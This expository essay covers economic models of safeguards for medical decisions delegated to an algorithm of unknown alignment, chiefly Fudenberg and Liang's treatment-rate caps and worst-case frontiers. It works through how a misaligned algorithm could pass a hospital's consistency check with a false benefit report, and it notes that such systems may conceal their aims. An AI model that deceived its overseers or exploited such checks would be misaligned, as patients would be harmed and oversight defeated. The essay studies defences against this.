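# Designing safeguards for medical decisions made by an algorithm whose alignment with patient welfare cannot be verified

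## The problem: a treatment decision in the hands of an algorithm that cannot be checked

Health systems already use algorithms to help decide which patients get extra care, and may eventually use them for riskier decisions, such as who undergoes an invasive procedure. An algorithm is *aligned* if it pursues the objective of the institution that deploys it, here the welfare of patients, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. The institution often cannot tell whether its algorithm is aligned, but it can set limits in advance on what information the algorithm receives and what it may do. There is a small literature in economic theory on which limits keep the damage tolerable if the algorithm is misaligned without losing the benefit if it is aligned.

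The central work is *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern University. The first version (2025) studies which patient attributes to reveal to an algorithm that then predicts who needs treatment. In the revised version (2026), the algorithm chooses the patients itself, within a fixed number for each patient group.

Their 2025 example is cardiac ablation, in which a doctor destroys small areas of heart tissue that set off an irregular rhythm. Some patients improve, while others get no benefit or suffer a complication. Doctors currently recommend ablation based on age, arrhythmia burden (roughly, how much of the time the heart is out of rhythm) and a few other summary statistics. An algorithm could use much more data, including the timing of the episodes, the patient's diet and recent travel. If some pattern in those data separates the patients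 who will benefit from those who will not, the algorithm may find it even if no cardiologist would. The cardiologist would then have a list of patients recommended for ablation, but no good way to tell why the algorithm chose them.

### Rules for an agent that knows more than the designer

Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Brooks (2026), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describes it as the mathematical study of processes for social choice, focused mainly on welfare, participants' incentives, and the information scattered among them. Leonid Hurwicz began the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson refined it, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*. The *designer* is whoever sets the rules, in this case a hospital or a regulator.

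Delegation is the part of the field closest to the hospital's problem. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) models a principal facing an agent who is better informed but biased. The principal cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does, so it commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent pick the one it prefers. A hospital is in much the same position, since it cannot pay an algorithm to behave well but can limit its choices. The results are hard to carry over, however. For example, Alonso and Matouschek show that the best permitted set is a single interval when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A hospital cannot apply that condition because it does not know how close the algorithm's preferences are to its own.

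The traditional way to handle an unknown is to assign it a probability and maximise the expected result. Robust mechanism design doesn't do this for at least some of the unknowns. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, shows why one might avoid it, using the example of a seller with one object and two potential buyers. With probability one half the buyers value the object identically, and otherwise their values are independent. A seller who is certain of those odds can charge the higher bidder the full amount of the bid and also make both buyers take a side bet, which pays each of them 1 if their bids match and costs each of them 1 if they differ. An honest buyer breaks even on the bet on average, while a buyer who underbids is sure to lose it. In theory the seller captures the entire gain from trade, but Carroll doubts that anyone would see such an auction in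 practice, because it depends on the seller having the distribution exactly right and on the buyers sharing the seller's confidence.

A hospital that tuned its safeguards to, say, a 3 per cent chance of misalignment would be in the seller's position, with rather less evidence for the number. Hurwicz had already suggested an alternative in 1972, in a passage that Brooks quotes. A designer who knows which environments are possible, but not how probable each one is, might judge a rule by its worst outcome. Whether that is the right way to judge is a separate dispute, and the starting point here is only that the designer can list the possibilities but has no trustworthy probabilities for them.

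### Misalignment and error

Fudenberg and Liang use "misalignment" to mean the risk that an AI system uses its discretion in ways that diverge from the designer's objective. This can arise because developers trained the system on a measurable stand-in for the true goal, or because they lacked the means to train it towards that goal at all. The system need not be malicious, conscious or deceptive, though in extreme cases it conceals what it is doing.

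Misalignment differs from error in a way that affects how much data the algorithm should be given. Suppose that 40 patients out of 100 would benefit from a procedure and the hospital has 40 places. Without information about who would benefit, an algorithm can do no better or worse than filling the places at random, which reaches about 16 of the 40, whatever its aim. If it is then given a blood marker that perfectly separates the two kinds of patient, an aligned algorithm will reach all 40, while one with the opposite aim will fill every place with someone the procedure cannot help.

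Richer inputs usually help a system that merely makes mistakes, apart from statistical problems such as overfitting (mistaking accidents in past data for real patterns). But the same inputs make it easier for a misaligned system to pick the wrong patients. Fudenberg and Liang base their case for restricting inputs on this point.

A widely used American algorithm shows how misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. Many US health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra resources and attention. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one such product with patients' actual health. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. At the same score,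 Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The system automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and flagged those between the 55th and 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's input, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

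The algorithm's makers designed it to predict future health-care costs, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients received less care than white patients with the same illnesses and therefore cost less, so predicted costs understated their need. More insurance records would have made the cost predictions more accurate without closing this gap. The manufacturer and the researchers instead changed what the algorithm predicted. Their version combined predicted costs with predictions about chronic conditions, and it reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

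The Practice Fusion case is more serious because a drug company paid to shape the advice. Practice Fusion supplied free electronic health records to tens of thousands of American healthcare providers and made money partly from drug companies that sponsored clinical prompts, messages that appear on the doctor's screen during a visit. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes a deal in which an unnamed opioid maker agreed to pay $144,600 for a retrospective analysis and $815,100 for work on the prompts. Practice Fusion had projected in its own sales model that the opioid maker would gain 2,777 patients and between about $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. The prompts ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

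On screen, the prompts looked like ordinary good practice. One encouraged the doctor to record a pain score, and another suggested a standard pain questionnaire. The last called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments that gave extended-release opioids the same standing as physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had just advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did start opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. People at both companies had read that guidance while they designed the prompts, and the companies' contract included a promise to follow national evidence-based guidelines.

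Providers who received the prompts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than providers who did not. The prompts may not have caused the difference, since they went to doctors with patients in pain, who might have prescribed more opioids anyway. The purpose of the scheme is clear, however. Practice Fusion paid $145 million to resolve the criminal and civil investigations, and the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* calls the prosecution the first criminal action against a vendor of health records. The settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements, but the government's claims about those remain allegations.

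These prompts were simple rules, not AI in any modern sense, and a doctor signed every prescription. Much of the evidence of the prompts' purpose came from internal emails and sales presentations that the prescribing doctors had no access to. Still, both cases are mild by the standard of the formal theory, where Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is an algorithm that works directly against the designer. Cost tracks illness to a fair degree, and some patients do need strong opioids.

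### What a hospital can and cannot check

A hospital could try to check the algorithm by looking inside it or asking for its reasons. Looking inside is hard for large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) calls these models inscrutable because in most of them nobody can map how a query leads to a response. Asking for reasons is easy but may reveal little. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four language models, since replaced by newer versions, on an oncology case and a cardiology case, adding statements such as a patient's wish to put quality of life ahead of length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. The pilot was small,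 the models scored their own aggressiveness, and a modest shift may sometimes be the right one. Still, a hospital that read only the explanations would not have seen how little the recommendations changed.

Another response is to test the algorithm's predictions against established data. If doctors know that ablation works better in patients under 40, for example, they can check that the predictions agree. Fudenberg and Liang show why agreement is not enough. A treatment might work for 40 per cent of a population, which an attribute of unknown significance splits into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The designer asks the algorithm for the chance of benefit in each group and treats patients for whom it is at least one half. If everyone in the smaller group would benefit and nobody in the larger one would, a misaligned algorithm can still report no chance of benefit in the smaller group and a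 two-thirds chance in the larger one. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the known success rate. The hospital then treats all the patients who cannot benefit and none of those who can.

Even if the algorithm were transparent, its decisions would still be hard to check, because a patient either has the ablation or does not, and nobody observes the other outcome. A treated patient who does badly might have done worse without it. Randomised trials can estimate a treatment's average effect, but not its effect on each individual. Suppose that 60 per cent of treated patients recover in a trial, compared with 40 per cent of untreated patients. The treatment may have helped 20 per cent of patients and harmed nobody, but the results would be the same if it had helped 60 per cent and harmed the other 40 per cent.

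A hospital still has coarser information. It can count how many patients it treats in each group, and it can know from past experience roughly what share of a group would benefit, the group's *base rate*. Fudenberg and Liang build their safeguards on these two quantities. US regulators already use the first kind of number in hiring and lending, where selection and approval rates by group help identify cases that need a closer look. A count does not show whether the right patients were chosen. In the risk-score case, anyone could have calculated the 17.7 per cent, but showing that it was far too low took a separate measure of illness. However, nothing the algorithm reports can change a count, so a limit on how many patients are treated holds whatever the algorithm's aims.

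Fudenberg and Liang treat the base rate as known exactly, but the trial just described is consistent with anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of patients benefiting. If a condition almost never clears up untreated, the recovery rate among treated patients is close to the base rate. For other conditions, a careful designer would have to work with a range.

### Whose idea of welfare

An algorithm can be aligned only with a stated objective, and "patient welfare" is not yet one. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is at the 10th percentile for height, has no known cause for his short stature, and might receive growth hormone. His endocrinologist may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a gain in height that will probably be small or nil. The boy may think even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth it. His parents, the insurer and the drug maker may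 each see it differently. Better data on the drug would only narrow this dispute, because the parties attach different values to the same outcomes. A language model will argue for whichever side it is told to represent. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 take the part of the doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn.

Models also have default leanings about how aggressively to treat patients. When Basu's vignettes included no patient preferences, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on the five-point scale of aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Two vignettes are too few to establish a model's general leaning, but they are enough to show that a hospital choosing a model may unknowingly be choosing how aggressively its patients are treated. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard has proposed labels that would disclose such leanings, according to the University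 of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. These labels would help a hospital compare products but would not show which leaning is right for its patients.

The formal models leave out the dispute. In Fudenberg and Liang, a treated patient counts as +1 if they benefit and −1 if they do not, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The designer and the aligned algorithm share this scoring, and patients have no say in it. A hospital that adopts the wrong scoring can therefore have an algorithm that is aligned in the formal sense but still passes over the sickest patients, as the cost-based risk score did.

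## Capping how many patients are treated: the worst and best case

Once a hospital has decided how to score outcomes, it can calculate how much harm a misaligned algorithm could do. Under the +1, −1 and 0 scoring that Fudenberg and Liang use, limiting the number of patients treated also limits the harm, and the hospital can find the maximum harm by simple counting.

By April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang had moved from predictions to fixed treatment numbers. The June 2026 version, which MIT Economics' *Working Papers* still listed as current in late 2026, keeps the fixed numbers. The model with fixed numbers is simpler, and it makes a weakness in the prediction model easy to see.

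### How the model works

Patients fall into groups that the hospital can observe, such as age bands. The hospital knows each group's size and its base rate p, the fraction of patients in the group who would benefit from treatment. The algorithm receives each patient's group and further data, such as genomic markers, medical images or clinical notes. The hospital does not know how these further data relate to benefit.

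Fudenberg and Liang describe this ignorance with an *ambiguity set*, which contains every probability distribution that matches the group sizes and base rates the hospital knows. The hospital can also assume a limit on how much the data reveal about benefit, but in the simplest case it doesn't. For a group with a base rate of 30 per cent, the set then includes a distribution in which the data reveal nothing about who would benefit. It also includes one in which some pattern in the scans marks exactly the 30 patients in 100 who would benefit. The hospital doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set.

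The hospital moves first by committing to a treatment rate r for each group, without knowing which distribution is true or whether the algorithm is aligned. Nature, the economist's term for whatever determines the unknown facts, then selects the true distribution from the ambiguity set. The algorithm knows that distribution and chooses the patients. Its only constraint is that it must fill the rate exactly, so at a rate of 0.3 it must choose 30 patients from a group of 100. The hospital then treats the patients it chose.

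In the model, the algorithm is either aligned and chooses the patients who make the hospital's average payoff as high as possible, or misaligned and chooses those who make it as low as possible. The hospital judges each treatment rate by its worst-case and best-case payoffs. The worst case is that the algorithm is misaligned and the true distribution is the most damaging one in the set, and the best case is that the algorithm is aligned and the true distribution is the most helpful one.

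As in the blood-marker example, a hostile algorithm needs informative data as much as an aligned one does. If nothing limits what the data can reveal, the worst and best cases therefore both occur when the data are perfectly informative, and they differ only in the algorithm's aim.

Fudenberg and Liang make the strong assumption that the algorithm knows the true distribution, because they are concerned with a sophisticated system that pursues the wrong goal rather than a prediction tool that makes noisy errors. A real algorithm would know less, so its results would fall somewhere between the worst and best cases.

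The nearest earlier model, by their own account, comes from hiring. Alexander Frankel's *Selecting applicants* (2021) considers a firm that lets a manager choose whom to hire, because the manager knows more about the applicants, but caps the share the manager can hire.

### Deriving the two extremes

Take a single group, and let m be the share of its members who both receive treatment and benefit from it. The hospital treats a share r in total, so r − m receive treatment without benefiting. The average payoff is therefore

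m − (r − m) = 2m − r.

The hospital has fixed r, so the payoff depends only on m, the overlap between the patients it treats and the patients who would benefit. The overlap cannot be larger than either of those two sets, so it is at most the smaller of p and r. If p and r add up to more than 1, the two sets do not fit side by side in the group and must overlap by at least p + r − 1. Otherwise they need not overlap at all. So

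max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ m ≤ min(p, r).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Putting them into the payoff gives the two extremes:

worst case = 2 max(0, p + r − 1) − r

best case = 2 min(p, r) − r.

These formulas don't depend on what kind of data the algorithm has. Fudenberg and Liang prove that data with only two possible values, one for the patients the algorithm selects and one for the rest, can produce every outcome that richer data can, provided both are subject to the same limits on what they reveal.

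The table applies the formulas to a group in which 30 per cent of patients would benefit and to one in which 70 per cent would.

| Treatment rate r | Worst case, p = 0.3 | Best case, p = 0.3 | Worst case, p = 0.7 | Best case, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
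| 0.85 | −0.55 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first group, a hospital that ignores the algorithm should treat nobody, because most patients would not benefit. Its payoff is then 0 whatever the algorithm's aim, so the group's *distrust point* is (0, 0), with the worst case written first. If the hospital sets the treatment rate equal to the base rate of 0.3, an aligned algorithm gives all 30 places to the 30 patients who would benefit, while a misaligned one gives them to 30 of the 70 who would not. This is the *reliance point*, (−0.3, 0.3). Any rate r from 0 to 0.3 gives the pair (−r, r). Going slightly above 0.3 makes both numbers worse, since even an aligned algorithm has run out of patients to help, and every higher rate is also worse than 0.3 in both cases.

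In the second group, the hospital's best choice without the algorithm is to treat everyone. Seventy patients gain and 30 lose, which gives a distrust point of (0.4, 0.4). At a treatment rate of 0.7, an aligned algorithm again treats exactly the patients who would gain, for a payoff of 0.7. Only 30 patients would lose, so a misaligned algorithm must give at least 40 of its 70 places to patients who would gain. The worst case is therefore 40 gains and 30 losses, a payoff of 0.1, which makes the reliance point (0.1, 0.7). This worst case is slightly better than treating nobody but much worse than treating everyone.

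The useful rates in this group run from 0.7 to 1. The hospital would treat everyone by default and let the algorithm exclude up to 30 patients in 100.

### A one-for-one trade

The *risk-reward frontier*, as Fudenberg and Liang call it, is the set of worst-case and best-case pairs in which neither value can be improved without worsening the other. They prove in Proposition 1 that, when the hospital places no limit on how informative the data can be, this frontier is a straight line from the distrust point to the reliance point. The line has slope −1, so any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. It runs from (0, 0) to (−0.3, 0.3) in the first group and from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.7) in the second.

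This follows from what the hospital lets the algorithm decide. In the first group, the algorithm allocates places for treatment. An aligned algorithm gives a place to someone who benefits, for +1, and a misaligned one gives it to someone who does not, for −1. In the second group, the algorithm chooses whom to exclude from treatment. An aligned algorithm uses an exclusion to spare a patient a useless procedure, which avoids a loss of 1, while a misaligned one uses it to deny treatment to someone who would have benefited, which forgoes a gain of 1.

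When a population has several groups, the hospital weights each group's payoffs by its share of the patients and adds them up. If half the patients belong to each of the two groups above, the frontier runs from (0.2, 0.2) to (−0.1, 0.5), again with slope −1. In either group, discretion lowers the worst-case payoff by as much as it raises the best-case payoff, so at this stage the hospital has no reason to prefer allowing discretion in one group over the other.

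The ratio of possible loss to possible gain depends on the scoring, however. If a needless ablation counted as −2, a rate of 0.3 in the first group would give a worst case of −0.6 and a best case of 0.3, so the possible loss would be twice the possible gain. The one-for-one ratio comes from counting a benefit and a needless treatment as equally large, which few cardiologists would accept for every procedure.

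Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a hospital should not rely on treatment rates alone. Lowering the rate in the first group from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts both the hospital's possible loss and its possible gain to a third. A better ratio of gain to loss requires limits on what the data can reveal. How low a hospital should set the rate depends on how much weight it gives to the worst case.

### Why the worst case never beats ignoring the algorithm

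In the table, the worst-case payoff is never higher than what the hospital gets by ignoring the algorithm, which is 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. This holds for every base rate and treatment rate.

A hostile algorithm can always ignore its data and fill its places by lottery. Each patient chosen this way benefits with probability p, so the average payoff is r(2p − 1). Since the algorithm minimizes the payoff, the worst case is never better than the lottery. The lottery is also never better than ignoring the algorithm. If p is at most one half, r(2p − 1) is zero or negative, and the hospital can get zero by treating nobody. If p is above one half, r(2p − 1) is at most 2p − 1, and the hospital can get that by treating everyone.

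In the blood-marker example, filling the 40 places by lottery gives a payoff of −0.08, so the hospital would do better to leave them empty. A hostile algorithm that can read the marker lowers the payoff to −0.4.

Limiting the data does not change this conclusion, because the lottery is available however little the algorithm knows. Whatever combination of rates and data limits the hospital chooses, its strongest guarantee is therefore the one it had before it bought the algorithm. The case for using an algorithm with unknown aims depends entirely on what happens if it is aligned.

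"Ignoring the algorithm" here means treating either everyone in a group or no one. The groups can be as fine as the hospital's own knowledge allows, so this can roughly represent a cardiologist who decides patient by patient. If doctors know how success varies with age and arrhythmia burden, each combination of the two can be its own group with its own base rate. Fudenberg and Liang treat leaving the decision to a human as equivalent to giving the algorithm no additional data. The comparison is fair as long as doctors have no useful knowledge that the groups leave out, but an experienced doctor may well have some.

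### What the cap is worth

If the hospital sets no rate, a misaligned algorithm decides how many patients to treat as well as which ones. It can treat everyone who would not benefit and nobody else, for a payoff of −(1 − p), where p is the share of patients who would benefit. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, this is −0.7, compared with −0.3 when the hospital fixes the rate at 0.3. In the group with a base rate of 0.7, it is −0.3, compared with 0.1 when the rate is fixed at 0.7. If only 10 per cent would benefit, the cap reduces the loss from 0.9 to 0.1.

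In each case the cap improves the worst case by the distance between 2p and 1. The improvement is largest when treatment rarely or nearly always works, and zero when exactly half the group would benefit. The cap leaves the best case unchanged, because an aligned algorithm with perfect data would have treated exactly the fraction p anyway. A hospital that is sure of its base rate can therefore impose it as the treatment rate without making either the best or the worst case worse.

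Where treatment usually fails, a hospital that is unsure of its base rate still gets most of the protection. If it treats 30 patients in 100, the worst case cannot fall below −0.3, whatever the base rate is. A mistake about the base rate affects the best case instead. If only 20 patients would benefit, an aligned algorithm gives the other ten places to patients who would not, and the best case falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Where treatment usually works, the guarantee is less secure because the worst case depends on the base rate. If the hospital treats 70 patients in 100, the worst case is 0.1 if 70 per cent would benefit but −0.1 if only 60 per cent would.

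The model's rate is an exact quota, so even an aligned algorithm has to fill it when its data are worthless. In the first group, with a rate of 0.3, it must treat 30 of every 100 patients. On average 9 of them benefit and 21 do not, so the hospital loses 12 points per 100 patients. If the rule were "at most 30", the algorithm could avoid this loss by treating nobody. The worst and best cases would stay the same, because a hostile algorithm and an aligned one with perfect data would both fill all 30 places anyway.

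The same change would be a mistake where treatment usually works. If the rule in the second group were "at most 70", a hostile algorithm could treat only the 30 patients who would not benefit, and the worst case would drop from 0.1 to −0.3. The hospital needs a minimum of 70 in that group, which would still let an aligned algorithm with worthless data treat everyone and match the hospital's default. A hospital would therefore want a maximum in groups where treatment usually fails and a minimum in groups where it usually works.

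A quota also has to cover a set period. Fudenberg and Liang note that with a finite number of patients, the algorithm can meet the rate by deciding after it has seen all of them. This suits a waiting list, but in a clinic where patients arrive throughout the year, the hospital would have to make early patients wait or set quotas for shorter periods. Shorter periods mean smaller batches, in which the share of patients who would benefit can differ substantially from the base rate.

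### The 2025 version: checking a report instead of counting

The first version of *Friend or Foe* does not cap how many patients are treated. The hospital controls the algorithm by choosing which extra patient attributes to reveal. It knows how common each attribute is, but not how the attribute relates to a patient's chance of benefiting from treatment. The algorithm reports that chance for patients with each attribute. The hospital checks that the report agrees with the known frequencies and base rates, then treats every patient whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. An aligned algorithm reports the true chances, while a misaligned one can report anything that passes the check.

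In this version the hospital either treats everyone in a segment of patients or treats no one in it. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the only information revealed is whether a patient went to college, and 37 per cent did. Depending on the report, the hospital may treat nobody, the 37 per cent, the other 63 per cent or everyone. The algorithm influences treatment by choosing among these options, which differ in how many patients are treated.

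In the false report described earlier, the algorithm claimed a two-thirds chance of benefit in the larger segment. As a result, the wrong 60 per cent of patients were treated, for a payoff of −3/5. If the treatment rate had been fixed at the base rate of 2/5, the payoff could not have fallen below −2/5.

The figure of −3/5 also equals −(1 − p), the worst a hostile algorithm could do with no safeguard. The hospital checked the report against everything it knew, but this did not reduce its worst possible loss.

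### When the false report works

The lie can work only if the base rate is high enough. To get the larger segment treated, the algorithm has to report at least a one-half chance of benefit there. If that segment contains a fraction 1 − p of the group, where p is the known base rate, the report implies that at least (1 − p)/2 of the whole group would benefit. This fraction can't exceed p, so p must be at least one third. With a base rate of 0.3, for example, the larger segment would hold 70 patients in 100, and the report would imply that at least 35 would benefit. The hospital knows that only 30 would, so it would reject the report.

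Similarly, when more than two thirds of a group would benefit from treatment, a misaligned algorithm cannot get the hospital to treat only the patients who would not. It would have to report a chance of benefit below one half for everyone else, and the average reported chance would then fall below the known base rate.

Below one third and above two thirds, therefore, the check has the same effect as a cap. In these cases, Fudenberg and Liang find the same frontier as in the later version, a line of slope −1 between ignoring the algorithm and relying on it fully. Between one third and two thirds, a hospital that reveals enough information for perfect targeting risks the full uncapped loss.

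### Revealing only rare segments

A cautious hospital can limit the damage in this version by revealing only attributes that single out a small part of a group. Suppose 25 per cent of patients would benefit, and the only attribute revealed separates 1 per cent of all patients from the other 99 per cent. The algorithm can then make the hospital mistreat at most 1 per cent of patients. It cannot get the other 99 per cent treated, because it would have to report that about half of them would benefit.

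The hospital can choose the size of the segment based on the loss it will risk. Suppose 30 per cent of the group would benefit and the hospital will accept mistreating 10 per cent. It can reveal an attribute that marks one cluster of 10 per cent, or several rarer ones that together make up no more than that. The algorithm could get the other 90 per cent treated only by reporting that at least 45 per cent of the group would benefit.

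This becomes harder as the base rate, p, approaches one half. When p is below one half, the segment has to be smaller than a fraction 1 − 2p of the group, or the algorithm can plausibly recommend treating everyone outside it. The limit is 20 per cent of the group for a base rate of 0.4 and 4 per cent for 0.48, and at one half no segment is small enough.

With a base rate of 2/5, a segment just under one fifth of the group gives a payoff pair close to (−1/5, 1/5), which Fudenberg and Liang call the *hedge point*. If the segment is exactly one fifth of the group, a hostile algorithm can report a one-half chance of benefit for the other four fifths. The hospital then treats them all, including every patient who would not benefit, and the worst case falls from −1/5 to −2/5.

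To get the best-case payoff of 2/5, the hospital has to reveal an attribute that separates 40 per cent of the group, which exposes it to the false report and a worst case of −3/5. The frontier therefore bends at the hedge point, (−1/5, 1/5). Each unit of possible gain adds one unit of possible loss between (0, 0) and the hedge point, and two units between the hedge point and (−3/5, 2/5).

The hospital reaches points on this second stretch by randomising between designs. If it tosses a coin to choose between the hedge point's attribute and the one that separates 40 per cent, its expected payoffs are −0.4 in the worst case and 0.3 in the best. An attribute that separates 30 per cent has the same best case but a worst case of −0.5.

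### Why the later design does at least as well

Capping the treatment rate removes the bend in the frontier. With a base rate of 2/5, the frontier in the 2026 version is a straight line from (0, 0) through (−1/5, 1/5) to (−2/5, 2/5), where each pair gives the worst-case payoff and then the best-case payoff. With the cap, a hospital that wants the full best-case payoff of 2/5 risks losing 2/5 instead of 3/5.

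Fudenberg and Liang show that the later design is never worse. If the hospital would treat a certain set of patients on the basis of a report, it can instead fix the treatment rate at the size of that set and let the algorithm pick the patients directly. An aligned algorithm can then pick the same set and do as much good as before. A misaligned one can still pick the wrong patients, but it can no longer change how many the hospital treats. The later design improves the frontier only for groups with base rates between one third and two thirds, except at exactly one half.

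The later design is also simpler for the hospital, which only has to count the treated patients in each group. The hospital no longer has to obtain a probability for every kind of patient and check that the whole set is consistent.

Even where the frontiers coincide, the two designs would probably perform differently in practice. Under the 2025 advice, the hospital picks attributes for their rarity, without knowing what they indicate, so the best case assumes that the rare segment happens to consist of patients who would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang mention having a TikTok account, which is common among young patients and rare among older ones, but there is little reason to think it would identify the older patients whom ablation helps. Under a treatment rate of 10 per cent, the algorithm can search all the data for the 10 patients in 100 most likely to benefit. Both designs have a best case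 of 0.1 and a worst case of −0.1, but an aligned algorithm is much more likely to come close to the best case under the treatment rate and, for the same reason, a misaligned one is more likely to come close to the worst.

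## Choosing the decision criterion: maximin, Hurwicz, regret or a probability

If 30 per cent of patients in a group would benefit from treatment, a hospital that only caps treatment can sensibly choose any rate r from 0 to 0.3. The worst case is then −r and the best case is r. To choose a rate, the hospital needs a decision criterion, which is a rule for weighing an option's good outcomes against its bad ones.

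Ruling out inferior decision rules cannot replace choosing a criterion, because it may rule out nothing. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using data that may not show which is better, however large the sample. They prove that, with normally distributed data, every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some.

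### Four criteria and the rates they lead to

Let a scenario s combine one possible aim of the algorithm with one distribution from the ambiguity set, and let U(r, s) be the hospital's average payoff at rate r in that scenario. Under Abraham Wald's maximin criterion, the hospital chooses the rate with the highest payoff in its worst scenario. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking rates by a weighted sum of their worst and best payoffs, with weight η on the worst. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret the same year. A rate's regret in a scenario is how far its payoff falls short of that of the best rate for that scenario, and the hospital chooses the rate whose largest regret is smallest. The traditional alternative is to give each scenario a probability π(s) and maximise the expected payoff.

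| Criterion | What the hospital does | Rate when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | maximises minₛ U(r, s) | 0 |
| Hurwicz | maximises η minₛ U(r, s) + (1 − η) maxₛ U(r, s) | 0.3 if η is below 1/2, 0 if it is above |
| Minimax regret | minimises maxₛ [best possible U in s − U(r, s)] | 0.15 |
| Expected payoff | maximises Σ π(s) U(r, s) | depends on the probabilities |

A hospital using maximin treats nobody, because every positive treatment rate has a negative worst case. Under the Hurwicz criterion, the value of a rate r up to 0.3 is η(−r) + (1 − η)r, or (1 − 2η)r. This rises with r when η is below 1/2 and falls when η is above it. The hospital therefore switches from a rate of 0.3 to 0 as η passes 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 all rates from 0 to 0.3 are equally good. The switching point depends on the scoring: if a needless treatment counted as −2, the value would be (1 − 3η)r and the hospital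 would stop using the algorithm at η = 1/3.

Fudenberg and Liang don't apply minimax regret, but it is easy to work out from their payoffs. If the algorithm is hostile and the data are perfect, the hospital should have treated nobody, so its regret at a treatment rate of r is r. If the algorithm is aligned and the data are perfect, the hospital should have chosen 0.3, so its regret is 0.3 − r. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at r = p/2 = 0.15. Scenarios with less informative data never produce a larger regret at that rate. A hospital that treats 15 patients in 100 has a largest regret of 0.15, compared with 0.3 if it treats nobody or treats 30. In a group where 70 per cent would benefit, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.85, halfway between treating 70 patients in 100 and treating everyone.

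Minimax regret gives a rate of 0.15 whether the hospital thinks misalignment very unlikely or fairly likely. A hospital that maximises expected payoff does take that probability into account, but crudely. Suppose it is sure that the data separate the patients perfectly, and it assigns probability q to misalignment. The expected payoff is then (1 − 2q)r, so the choice depends only on whether q is above or below one half. A hospital that couldn't justify an estimate of 3 per cent over one of 10 per cent might still be confident that q is below 50 per cent.

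Herrmann and colleagues (2026) defend this way of thinking in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They find that trusting an agent with every problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating in a particular context can be worthwhile even with significant misalignment if the agent is accurate enough or opens up better options. One difficulty is that the errors occur together, which the expected payoff ignores. At q = 0.1, it treats a one-in-ten chance of choosing 30 wrong patients in every 100 as equivalent to choosing 3 wrong patients for certain, though a hospital could reasonably consider the first worse.

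### Working with a range of probabilities

Two later criteria let the designer use a set Π of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave a foundation for choosing the option whose expected payoff is highest under the least favourable member of the set:

maximise min over π in Π of Σ π(s) U(r, s).

Fudenberg and Liang already treat the patient data this way. They calculate the average payoff under each distribution in the ambiguity set and then find the lowest. A hospital could do the same for misalignment. If it thinks the probability of misalignment is between 5 and 30 per cent and the data are perfect, the least favourable value is 30 per cent. This gives a payoff of 0.4r, so the hospital chooses a rate of 0.3. If the range extends above 50 per cent, the hospital treats nobody.

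Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci (2004) studied a version of the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule that also gives weight to the most favourable probability in the set. It puts weight η on the lowest expected payoff and 1 − η on the highest. For a hospital whose range runs from 5 to 60 per cent, these payoffs are −0.2r and 0.9r, so it would rely on the algorithm as long as η is below about 0.82. If the range shrinks to a single number, both rules become ordinary expected payoff. If it covers every possible probability, the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule becomes maximin and the weighted version becomes the Hurwicz criterion.

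These rules suit a hospital that knows something about its vendor, but not enough to justify a single number. The hospital still has to defend the ends of its range, and in this example the decision depends heavily on whether the upper end is above or below one half.

### What each criterion gives up

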